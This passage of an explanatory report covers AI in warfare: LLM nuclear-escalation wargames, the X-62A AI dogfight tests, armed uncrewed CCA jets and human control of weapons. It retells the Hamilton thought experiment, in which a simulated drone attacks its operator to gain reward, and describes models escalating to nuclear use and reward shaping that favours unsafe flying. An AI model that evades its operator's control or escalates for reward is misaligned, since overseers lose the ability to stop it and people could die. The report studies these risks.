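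Repeated turns also force a model to deal with the results of its earlier choices. In the benchmark, a model can threaten nuclear force and the question ends there. In Payne's game, the opponent usually ignores the threat, and the model then has to carry it out, back down or threaten again. The benchmark's low rate of nuclear use therefore doesn't show that the models' many threats are harmless, because the benchmark doesn't test what a model would do after a threat failed.

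The answer format may matter too, though nobody has measured by how much. The benchmark always lists "no escalation" next to a nuclear strike, which makes the choice stark, while a ladder of 30 steps lets a model approach nuclear use through a series of seemingly small changes. But the benchmark's short list may also understate the models' restraint. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers. Across all four subjects, the alternatives they proposed were mostly combinations of the listed options or versions with conditions attached.

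### Where the escalation comes from

Payne's study drew two replies in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about nuclear war. They argue that wargames exist to study how people judge and argue under pressure, and that a game between models is evidence only about models. Payne largely agrees, since he presents his results as a kind of machine psychology, but he hopes models can stand in for people once researchers know where the two differ.

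Panda and Reddie also offer a reason for the escalation. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve and contains little about how to accept a defeat. Governments add to the imbalance because deterrence requires them to sound willing to use their weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data.

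In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the design of the games, rather than the models, causes the escalation. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let models describe their moves freely and set their own aims. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson don't claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and their game differed from Payne's in two ways. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the goal and the answer format separately.

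Neither the training texts nor the rules of the game can explain the results alone. GPT-5.2 hardly ever chose to use nuclear weapons in one test and nearly always did in another, which its training texts cannot explain. Models also differed under the same rules. In the version of Touchent's game where the nuclear power was already sure to win, GPT-5.2 launched every time in English and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

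Touchent's main finding also points to the influence of training. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs but only 17 percent of Japanese ones. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. When victory was already certain and the prompt was in English, the model launched in 93 percent of runs if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often raised moral costs that the prompt had not mentioned. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on the victims, which fits Panda and Reddie's argument, although nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

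A seemingly minor change to the prompt can affect the results of such tests more than the choice of model. In that experiment, Sonnet launched in 40 percent of the English runs where victory was certain when it had no instruction about how to reason. Telling it to write out its analysis in English more than doubled the rate. Several models, Sonnet in particular, also refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, and took part only after he presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

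If League and Dawson are right that goals drive escalation, this is only partly reassuring, because military staff who ask a model for advice will normally give it a goal, such as holding territory. Rivera and colleagues made the same point about their own prompts in 2024. The version in which Red had orders to win may be closer to real use than the two peaceful versions.

### People, advisers and newer models

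Neither Payne's tournament nor the benchmark included human players. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but historical leaders were not playing a game that awarded points for territory. People also take more risks in wargames than in life, and League and Dawson list this bias towards action among the known weaknesses of human games. Testing whether models use nuclear weapons more readily than people would require models and experts to play the same nuclear game under the same rules. Jensen and colleagues decided against a human baseline because experts disagree so much that it would have required a large and varied group, but they recommend one for future work.

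Even that comparison would not account for fear. Tong Zhao of Princeton University suggested, in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*, that models may not understand "stakes" as humans perceive them. People in an experiment, like the MPs who answered Schwartz and Horowitz's survey, understand the stakes but do not face them. Comparing a model with people in a game therefore cannot show whether it would behave like a president in a war.

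The two studies also did not measure how a model's answer affects people's decisions. In practice, an officer or official might ignore the answer, argue with it or adopt it without much thought. Military staff already use chatbots for intelligence work, so this is the effect that matters most for nuclear command. An experiment could give teams of officials the same crisis, let only some teams consult a model, and compare their decisions. It could also vary the model's advice to see whether people notice when it is reckless.

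NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University, describes a June 2026 game about the defence of the Arctic in which people represented NATO and an AI system made Russia's decisions. The system kept up enough pressure to affect what the human players did. However, it tended to play Russia as a highly rational state and could leave out the leader's psychology and the regime's own interests. Officers who trained only against such an opponent might be badly prepared for a frightened or reckless one.

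All these results come from particular model versions. The Claude model in Payne's tournament dates from May 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. Touchent tested some of these, but his game differed too much from Payne's to show whether models have become more or less cautious. A military system would also have its own instructions, documents and software tools, any of which could change its advice. Jensen and colleagues therefore want each system tested in the form people will use.

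## The X-62A, a fighter jet flown by artificial intelligence

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has rebuilt so that engineers can make it handle like other aircraft or let software fly it. In September 2023, software flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, the first such contest in real aircraft. The software does only this job and is far narrower than a language model.

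The work began in simulation. In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Air Combat Evolution, which used dogfighting to find out whether pilots could come to trust AI. For its opening contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams wrote programs to fly simulated F-16s. The programs first fought five test opponents from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (Host, 2020, *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials*). In the final in August 2020, according to DARPA (2020), the champion program, from Heron Systems, won five straight fights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", who flew in a virtual reality simulator.

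The contest favoured the program by giving it exact data about both aircraft at every moment. An Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the program's aiming "superhuman", but he also warned, according to Aviation Today (2020), that the simulation was still far from real F-16 training. The Washington Times (2024) reports that the developers had not yet trained the program to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

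### How a program learns to dogfight

Lockheed Martin's entry came second and also beat an expert Air Force pilot five times out of five. Its designers described it in detail, so it is a good example of how reinforcement learning works. According to Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the program repeated a short cycle 50 times per simulated second:

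1. It read the *state*, which included the position, speed and orientation of both aircraft.
2. It chose an *action*, meaning settings for the throttle and the control surfaces on the wings and tail.
3. The simulator moved both aircraft and returned a *reward*, a number that was higher when things went well.

The simulated jets did not fire bullets. A jet damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, in front of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was:

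(3,000 − d) / 2,500

This gives one point per second at 500 feet and none at 3,000. An untrained program almost never points the aircraft's nose that precisely, so if it were rewarded only for damage, it might never score and never learn. The engineers therefore used a technique called reward shaping, adding smaller rewards for useful steps such as getting behind the opponent.

During training, the software adjusts the program so that it more often chooses actions that lead to a high total reward. Later rewards count for less. Lockheed's design multiplied a reward by 0.99 for each time step of delay, so a reward one second away counted for about 60 percent of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away for 8 percent. The program also earned a bonus for varying its actions, which kept it from settling too early on a mediocre tactic.

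The program practised against easy scripted opponents until it won often enough, then against harder ones, including earlier versions of itself. The engineers trained three sets of tactics, one for getting into a secure position behind the opponent and two for shooting. Each set took up to a month to train. They then trained a separate network to choose among the sets ten times a second.

### How a reward can produce unsafe flying

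The table applies the damage formula to one pass in which two jets fly straight at each other at a combined speed of 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second. The calculation assumes that the reward counts only damage and that the program keeps its opponent in the cone until it turns away.

| Distance at which the program turns away | Points from the pass | Time left before a collision |
|---|---|---|
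| 2,000 feet | 0.11 | 1.1 seconds |
| 1,000 feet | 0.45 | 0.6 seconds |
| 500 feet | 0.71 | 0.3 seconds |

The program scores six times as many points by holding its aim until 500 feet as by turning away at 2,000 feet. Unless the simulator also deducts points for a collision, training does not teach it to turn earlier.

Lockheed's two sets of shooting tactics learned to attack head-on because their reward ignored the direction of approach. Only the third set had a penalty for getting too close, and it applied only to a chase from behind. The engineers also penalised low flying. Any jet that went below 1,000 feet lost the fight, and the penalty began a few hundred feet above that. Although each set of tactics had learned to stay high, switching between them could take the jet too low, so the network that chose among them needed the same penalty.

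A program will also take a penalized action whenever the expected gain is larger than the penalty. Real aircraft therefore need limits that the program cannot override, whatever the expected gain.

A much more famous story about a bad reward is untrue. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. According to the society's summary, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted, he described a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final approval. In his account, the drone had learned that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so it attacked the operator who kept refusing permission. In the next part of the story, which Aviacionline quotes, the drone destroyed the tower that the operator used to communicate with it.

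Hamilton then told the society that he "misspoke" and that the story was a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he said in the society's correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces. According to the correction, the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated.

Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible. He was right in principle, because a drone that earns points only for destroying targets gains nothing by obeying an operator who refuses a strike. But it could learn to attack its operator only if the simulator allowed it to do so. Developers could also remove the incentive by giving no points for strikes without approval. The story illustrates a known problem with rewards, but it is not evidence that any military system has behaved this way.

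### From the simulator to the air

A program that wins in a simulator may fly badly in a real jet, because no simulator reproduces the aircraft and the air exactly. Even small differences can matter. When Pope and colleagues moved their program to a different type of graphics chip, its outputs changed by about a millionth, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. Over thousands of steps, this sometimes turned a win into a loss. They solved the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places during training.

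AI programs first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes several days of flights with programs from four developers, against simulated enemies and with simulated weapons. The team had no major problems but found "some differences" from the simulations. DARPA had planned to try the programs on smaller aircraft first, but skipped that phase and saved a year or more. A safety pilot on board the X-62A could take control, which reduced the risk of skipping it.

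*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the Air Force's own account, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, but the number of lines changed does not show how serious the problems were.

In the dogfights against the piloted F-16, the team had the X-62A fly defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and finally nose-to-nose passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they would have closed that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots could switch off the AI independently of its software. They never had to do so during the dogfights, though this does not rule out their having done so on other flights.

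A second gives a safety pilot very little time to notice and correct a mistake, so the program also had to stay within limits by itself. According to a Pentagon summary quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), these limits covered the speeds and forces the aircraft could stand, collisions with the ground and other aircraft, the rules for combat training, and a clear line of fire. The team trained and tested the programs on these limits "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that nobody could yet prove mathematically that a program would always obey them.

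Without such a proof, confidence has to come from testing, and 21 flights are few. Even if all of them had been flawless, they would rule out only a failure rate above about 13 percent per flight, with 95 percent confidence. The actual evidence was weaker because the software kept changing, and a flight with one version is limited evidence about the next. The tests showed that a learned program could fly a fighter close to another aircraft under supervision, but they could not show that it was as safe as a trained pilot.

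### What the dogfights left out

The Pentagon has not said who won the 2023 dogfights. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said that December that AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he was describing a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters and did not give the results of these flights. In May 2024 he rode in the X-62A. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the aircraft manoeuvred at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet. After the flight, Kendall said he would trust the AI with the ability to launch weapons.

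A flight like Kendall's is poor evidence for that, because firing a weapon safely requires tasks the program had not done. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by a military test pilot, notes that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors and had not faced uncooperative opponents or contested environments, in which the enemy interferes, for example by jamming radars and radio links. The program therefore did not have to find its opponent or identify it as the target. It had no airliner or friendly jet to rule out, and it fired no live weapons.

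*A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) finds that dogfights are the most common subject for machine-learning programs, although most real engagements now take place beyond visual range, where pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. Dogfights suit reinforcement learning because they are short and have a clear winner. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, said that dogfighting was just "the problem to solve" so that the school could start testing AI in the air.

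This also limits an argument Kendall made from the tests. "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose," he said, because a good pilot needs a few tenths of a second to react and an AI needs a microsecond. A microsecond is an exaggeration for a complete system, since Lockheed's simulated pilot acted every 20 milliseconds and a real jet takes time to respond to its controls. But even 20 milliseconds is about ten times faster than a person, which could decide a close turning fight. Speed is a good reason to let software steer but a weaker reason to let it choose what to shoot, particularly at long range, where a pilot may have time to approve a missile launch while the software keeps flying.

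DARPA's original idea was a similar division of labour, in which the AI would handle the dogfight while the pilot managed the wider battle. Researchers in Iowa tested whether pilots would accept this by putting them in jet trainers with sensors that recorded their physical reactions. Such measurements can show whether a pilot trusts the AI, but they can't establish that the trust is justified.

### Real sensors and longer ranges

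Saab, the Swedish company that makes the Gripen fighter, and Helsing, a European defence technology company, tested a similar arrangement for long-range air combat in 2025. Helsing's program, Centaur, flew a Gripen E over the Baltic Sea three times between 28 May and 3 June, with a safety pilot who could take back control at any time. Centaur had learned by playing against itself, and Helsing (2025) says it can gain decades of simulated combat experience in 24 hours.

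In the last flight, Centaur used live sensor data to track a real opponent, an older Gripen D with a human pilot. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reports that the team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and switched off outside help from command and control. When Centaur reached the point for firing, it signalled the pilot, who was thus in the loop for the shot but on the loop for the flying.

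Neither company published a score. Marcus Wandt, a Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, told journalists that "it is not a given who will win" between the program and a human, according to Business Standard. He expected the pilots' chances to shrink quickly. Both companies want to sell the technology, so his comment is at best an informed opinion.

The X-62A began using a real sensor in April 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights against a T-38 jet, which the program tracked with an infrared pod. This filled one of the gaps in the earlier tests, but the target was a single known aircraft, and Lockheed did not say how many attempts failed. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel series of flights that tested extra safety rules, which stop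 an AI-flown aircraft from breaking limits set by its users. A program can't break such limits to gain points. The Air Force plans to add a radar next.

The United States has also moved beyond a single test aircraft by fitting a group of ordinary F-16s with equipment that lets AI fly them, under a programme called VENOM. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* reports that these jets began check flights in June 2026, after months of ground tests, and flew under AI control in July. A pilot sits in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) calls this "human-on-the-loop" testing, which here refers to human supervision of the flying, not of the use of weapons. The next steps are combat beyond visual range and flights with several aircraft. DARPA expects the results to help the armed uncrewed jets that will accompany piloted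 fighters.

Saab revealed in the autumn of 2026 that it had also been testing its own AI programs on the Gripen E for about two years. Its head of advanced programmes told journalists that they are ready for operational use and that the only delay is the time the Swedish forces need to absorb them, which might be "months, or single digits of years". AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) attributes the fast pace partly to the Gripen E's design, which separates mission software from the functions that keep the aircraft flying, so engineers can change one without touching the other. It also credits Saab's new computing centre, which can simulate a one-hour flight a billion times in the time its older computers took to simulate it 1,200 times.

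More simulator practice does not prepare a program for jamming or deception that the simulator's designers never thought of. James Valpiani, the Air Force general who ran DARPA's part of the F-16 work, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of a real war. His caution and Saab's confidence may concern different uses. Saab's programs also help with tasks such as assessing battle damage, and they could enter service on a Gripen with a pilot on board who still decides when to fire.

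## Armed uncrewed fighters built to fly with piloted jets

The US Air Force has ordered its first two models of collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will take orders from the pilots of piloted fighters. General Atomics, known for the Predator and Reaper drones, makes the YFQ-42A Vengeance, and Anduril, a newer defence technology company, makes the YFQ-44A Fury. Neither has a cockpit, so a person can intervene only by radio, whereas the X-62A carried a safety pilot during its AI dogfights.

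According to TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*, the YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A in October. In Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*, an Anduril engineer said that after "a single push of a button" the YFQ-44A took off, flew its mission and landed on its own. Weapons tests began only in 2026, so no one had to authorise a shot on these first flights.

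The Air Force ordered both jets into production in June 2026. The contracts cover three production lots, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that an Air Force official would not say how the companies will share them. According to DefenseScoop, the first lot must wait for the 2027 budget, in which the Air Force requested $996.5 million to start buying the jets. The Air Force wants at least 500 of them by 2032.

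Low cost is a large part of the appeal. The Air Force says each CCA costs about a third as much as an F-35A, which averages around $83 million. At that price, 500 CCAs would cost about as much as 170 F-35As. This excludes the CCAs' mission software, which the Air Force buys separately.

### Flight software, mission software and the commander

Flight software keeps a CCA in the air by controlling its engine, wings and tail. Mission software turns an order such as "patrol this area" into a route, a formation and a position from which to fire. The human commander sets the task and its limits, and decides whether to use a weapon.

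A simple error in the flight software can destroy the aircraft whatever the commander does. On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Nobody was hurt, and flights resumed in May after engineers changed the software.

The mission software comes from a separate competition. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) lists six companies that may develop it, three of which (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) also received options for production. Any approved product is supposed to work in either jet. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes a February 2026 flight in which the YFQ-42A used Collins software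 connected to the jet's own flight controls. Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that the company's YFQ-44A used mission software from two companies on a single flight later that month.

According to DroneXL (2026), the separation is meant to avoid dependence on one supplier. As in Saab's Gripen E, it also lets engineers change the mission software separately. But two mission programs may carry out the same order differently. A pilot who has learned how closely one program follows a suspicious aircraft may be surprised by another, and a safety test of one combination of jet and software provides only partial evidence about other combinations.

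### Who ordered the missile shots

The YFQ-44A fired its first missile, an AIM-120 AMRAAM, in a test that the Air Force announced in July 2026. An Anduril executive quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026) said that after the jet took off, the company's software received a target track, which is a running record of a target's position and movement. A human operator then ordered the jet to engage the target, and it fired.

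The target existed only as data. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an Air Force spokesperson described the missile as inert, which normally means it had no explosive warhead. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Kenneth Wilsbach, said in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) that the missile "was tracking the target". Presumably it followed simulated signals, since there was no aircraft to find. The test showed that an operator's order could produce a launch, but not whether the jet could find and correctly identify an aircraft, because the target's track came from outside the jet.

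The YFQ-42A followed in November, firing an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay over the China Lake range in California, also at a digital target. D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, notes that the YFQ-44A has no internal bay and had fired from under its wing. An internal bay makes an armed jet harder to see on radar but has little effect on human control. Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*, does not say who authorised the shot, though under the programme's rules it should have been a human operator.

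The U.S. Air Force set out those rules in its announcement of the July test, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. It said CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said the jets can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

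These statements are compatible if the pilot chooses a target and software handles the rest, such as moving into range and releasing the missile at the right moment. But the "parameters" could be narrow or broad. A pilot might approve an attack on one aircraft in the next two minutes, or on any hostile aircraft in a large area during the next hour. With the broader approval, software would choose the targets, and the human would be in the loop only by having set the boundaries.

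A pilot first directed a CCA from a fighter in early October 2026. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot of an F-22 gave "high-level tactical directives" to one YFQ-44A, whose software carried out the manoeuvres and some simulated combat tasks. Nobody fired a weapon. *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (Defense One, 2025) reports that, a year earlier, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20.

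The Air Force has therefore demonstrated the main parts of the idea separately, but none of these tests had a fighter pilot direct a CCA that found a real aircraft with its own sensors and then fired at it. The October test used only one CCA. The F-22 has only one seat, so a pilot who commands several uncrewed jets while flying the aircraft and watching for enemies will have little time to examine each request to fire. If the picture of the target comes from the uncrewed jet, the pilot may also be unable to check it independently. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had a similar problem.

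### When the radio link fails

An enemy can jam a radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Contact can also fail for harmless reasons, for instance when a turning aircraft's own body blocks its antenna. The Air Force has published little about how a CCA will respond, but the general sequence is familiar from older drones:

1. The software notices that expected messages have stopped and waits for a set time, since most gaps are short.
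2. It tries to restore contact by changing frequency, climbing or sending its messages through another aircraft. Control may pass to a different pilot.
3. If that fails, it follows instructions that people loaded before or during the flight.

Older drones that lose contact with their operators are usually programmed to fly to a safe area, circle there and eventually return home. This is also the most cautious choice for an armed jet, but it has dangers. Friendly air defences might mistake the silent aircraft for a hostile one, and an enemy who learned the return route could wait along it.

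A jet could also continue unarmed work, such as searching with its sensors or acting as a decoy. This work would not involve firing decisions, but the jet might still cross a border or fly towards a sensitive site after its commander had decided to withdraw.

The hardest case is a jet that fires under authority it received earlier. That authority could take several forms.

| What the pilot approved before the link failed | What the jet could do afterwards | Main danger |
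|---|---|---|
| No attack | Return or continue unarmed tasks | An enemy can take its missiles out of the fight by jamming |
| An attack on one identified aircraft | Finish that attack | It may lose the target and pick up another aircraft |
| Attacks on any hostile aircraft in a set area and time | Select and attack targets | A friendly or civilian aircraft may enter the area |
| Firing in self-defence | Attack whatever seems to threaten it | A harmless manoeuvre may look like an attack |

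Finishing an attack on one identified aircraft resembles what an AMRAAM missile already does after launch. But the missile flies for a few minutes at most, while an uncrewed jet could still be acting on a pilot's approval an hour later. An aircraft flying at 500 knots can travel 15 kilometres in a minute, so one minute after it was last detected it could be anywhere within about 750 square kilometres. After five minutes, that area grows to nearly 19,000 square kilometres. This does not matter much if the jet has tracked the aircraft continuously. If it has lost track, it must identify the target again, and the pilot's original judgement no longer protects anyone else in the area.

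If a CCA has been approved to attack across a whole area, or in self-defence, no human is in the loop once it loses its link. Without a link, the Air Force cannot literally keep its promise that a human operator has command "at all times". It can still keep its promise about weapons, but only if the CCA holds its fire or attacks only targets that a person has already chosen.

People cut off from their commanders can make the same mistake. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence operator shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the operator mistook it for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors because communications had failed, and had ten seconds to decide. A rule to hold fire without contact would have saved the airliner, but it would also have let a real cruise missile through, so air forces find such rules hard to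 accept.

### Why jamming creates pressure to remove the human

If a CCA returns to base whenever it loses contact, an enemy could force the $28 million jet to leave a battle just by jamming its link. The piloted fighters relying on its missiles would then be more exposed. The Air Force expects to need CCAs most against an opponent such as China, which would try to jam their links from the start.

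Giving way to this pressure would also be easy. A CCA already has software that can fly, follow a target and complete a firing sequence, so a commander might only need to change its settings and get permission for it to attack without contact. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not ban that outright. Officials can spend months reviewing such a change in peacetime, but they might approve it overnight after a week of losses, particularly if they believed the other side had already done so.

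There are better ways to deal with some jamming. CCAs are meant to fly with piloted fighters, which may be much closer to them than an enemy's jammer is. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if a pilot is 20 kilometres away and a jammer is 200, the pilot's signal arrives 100 times stronger at equal transmitting power. A jammer can use far more power, but the pilot's link can use a narrow beam and change frequency rapidly to make jamming harder. A brief message approving one target also needs much less capacity than the live video needed to fly the aircraft remotely. The pressure to remove the human is therefore weakest when CCAs stay close to the piloted fighters. It grows if the Air Force sends them far ahead to keep pilots out of danger, which is one of the main reasons for buying CCAs.

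### Turkey, Australia and China

Turkey and Australia fired air-to-air missiles from uncrewed jets before the United States did, and they used physical targets. Turkey's Kizilelma, made by the drone company Baykar, hit a jet-powered target drone in late 2025. Baykar said the Kizilelma's own radar tracked the target, which makes this a more complete test of finding and hitting an aircraft than either American shot. Trevithick does not identify who approved the Turkish shot.

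Australia's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed there, destroyed a target drone with an AMRAAM in December 2025. According to Boeing, a piloted F/A-18F found the target and shared its position, the MQ-28 moved into place, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the attack. The operator therefore had information from another crewed aircraft as well as from the uncrewed jet. However, a known target drone on a test range is much easier to identify than an unknown aircraft in crowded airspace.

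China has shown several uncrewed jets but has published almost nothing about how people control them. In November 2025, its air force released video of the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flying with piloted J-20 and J-16D jets. A parade in Beijing that September had included larger models that looked like fighters. Some J-20s have a second seat for a crew member who might direct uncrewed aircraft. The parade and the video don't show what the drones' software can do. American planners may still assume it is highly capable, which would add to the pressure to automate.

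### Mistakes, attacks on the software and fast clashes

The Air Force hopes that CCAs will carry extra missiles, extend the reach of its sensors and keep crews out of the most dangerous places. The benefit to crews is the easiest to accept, since a jet without a pilot can be shot down without killing anyone on board. The other two depend on how the jets perform in battle. *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September 2026 that CCAs would join crewed forces in an exercise called Emerald Flag, from which the Air Force would learn more than from separate demonstrations.

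Misidentification is the most ordinary risk, and people cause it too, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. A CCA could make a mistaken shot less likely by taking more risks than a piloted fighter to identify the other aircraft, for example by flying close enough to see it with a camera. A commander would have to be willing to risk losing the CCA for that extra certainty.

An attacker who broke into the software might be able to cause harm without taking over the whole aircraft. In the July test, the YFQ-44A received its target track from an outside source, and a false track could lead even a careful pilot to approve an attack on the wrong aircraft. Encryption makes such tampering difficult, and piloted fighters also use shared data that an enemy could falsify. The risk with CCAs differs in scale, because if hundreds of them run the same mission software, one hidden fault could affect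 them all on the same day.

Clashes between opposing uncrewed jets could also escalate faster than commanders could follow. For example, two jets might meet over disputed waters, each with permission to fire in self-defence. If one pointed its radar at the other to identify it, the second jet's software might classify this as preparation for an attack and fire. The first might then fire back, and nearby aircraft might join in. Both sides might have followed their rules, and each might believe that the other started the fight. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. This was a single exploratory game, so it shows that the danger is plausible but not how likely it is.

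The consequences would be worst near another country's nuclear forces. China's H-6N bomber can carry a nuclear-capable missile, while similar-looking H-6 models have conventional roles. Its DF-26 missile can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, so an attack on a launcher in a conventional war could look like the start of an attempt to destroy China's nuclear weapons. The first American CCAs will mainly fight other aircraft, which limits the danger to launchers on the ground but not to bombers. The Air Force could reduce both risks by programming the jets to stay out of certain areas and never to attack certain types of target without fresh approval, even if they lose radio contact.

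### Does losing an uncrewed aircraft lead to less retaliation?

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this with what he calls comparative wargames. An ordinary wargame follows one group through one crisis, so it can't show which detail caused the outcome. Lin-Greenberg gave groups of national security professionals crises that differed mainly in whether the enemy shot down a drone or a crewed aircraft. The groups discussed the loss and decided how to respond, which let him study their reasons as well as their choices.

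Groups that lost a drone responded with more restraint. Lin-Greenberg argues that leaders have less reason to strike back when no one has died or needs rescuing, and that they feel less anger and face less public demand for revenge. He found support for this "remote-controlled restraint" in a survey experiment and in historical cases.

An incident in June 2019 fits the idea. Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Donald Trump approved strikes but called them off. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This single case can't show whether he would have acted differently if the aircraft had carried a crew, a comparison that Lin-Greenberg's method allows.

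The finding supports one of the better arguments for uncrewed fighters, but applies only after a drone has been lost. Governments may send drones where they would not risk a crew, and enemies may be quicker to shoot at them. If losing a drone led to retaliation half as often as losing a crewed aircraft, but enemies shot down three times as many drones, retaliations would still rise by half.

The games were about the loss of a remotely piloted aircraft, but a CCA also carries missiles that can kill the crew of another aircraft. If a CCA killed a Chinese pilot, the Chinese government would have a reason to retaliate, and it might not believe an American explanation that a software error was to blame. American restraint after losing a drone would not help much in that crisis.

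### Nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft

No country has publicly fielded a reusable uncrewed combat aircraft armed with nuclear weapons, and the Air Force has announced no nuclear role for its CCAs. A government normally fires a nuclear missile only after deciding to strike, but Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile still in development, could be an exception. Russian officials said it flew for about 15 hours in an October 2025 test. Leaders might launch a weapon with that endurance well before deciding to attack, and they would then need a reliable way to call it off.

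The American B-21 bomber is the main case to watch. The Air Force said in 2022 that it had provided for uncrewed flights but had not decided to use that option. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who was then in charge of the Air Force's bombers, wanted a crew on board for nuclear missions, but his preference does not bind his successors. The American rule on keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions does not clearly require that human to be inside the aircraft.

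A bomber's crew can check an order, notice that something is wrong with the aircraft and fly home without radio contact. An uncrewed bomber would need software or a remote operator for each of these. Crews do not prevent every accident, however. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, after which the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air on routine alert.

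Cold War bombers also had a rule for lost contact. Under "positive control", bombers that took off in a crisis flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a valid order to continue. An uncrewed nuclear bomber could follow the same rule, but an enemy could then stop its attack by jamming the link, which would conflict with the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Programming the bomber to continue without contact would endanger the "never" half, because a president who changed their mind could not recall it.

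## American rules on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

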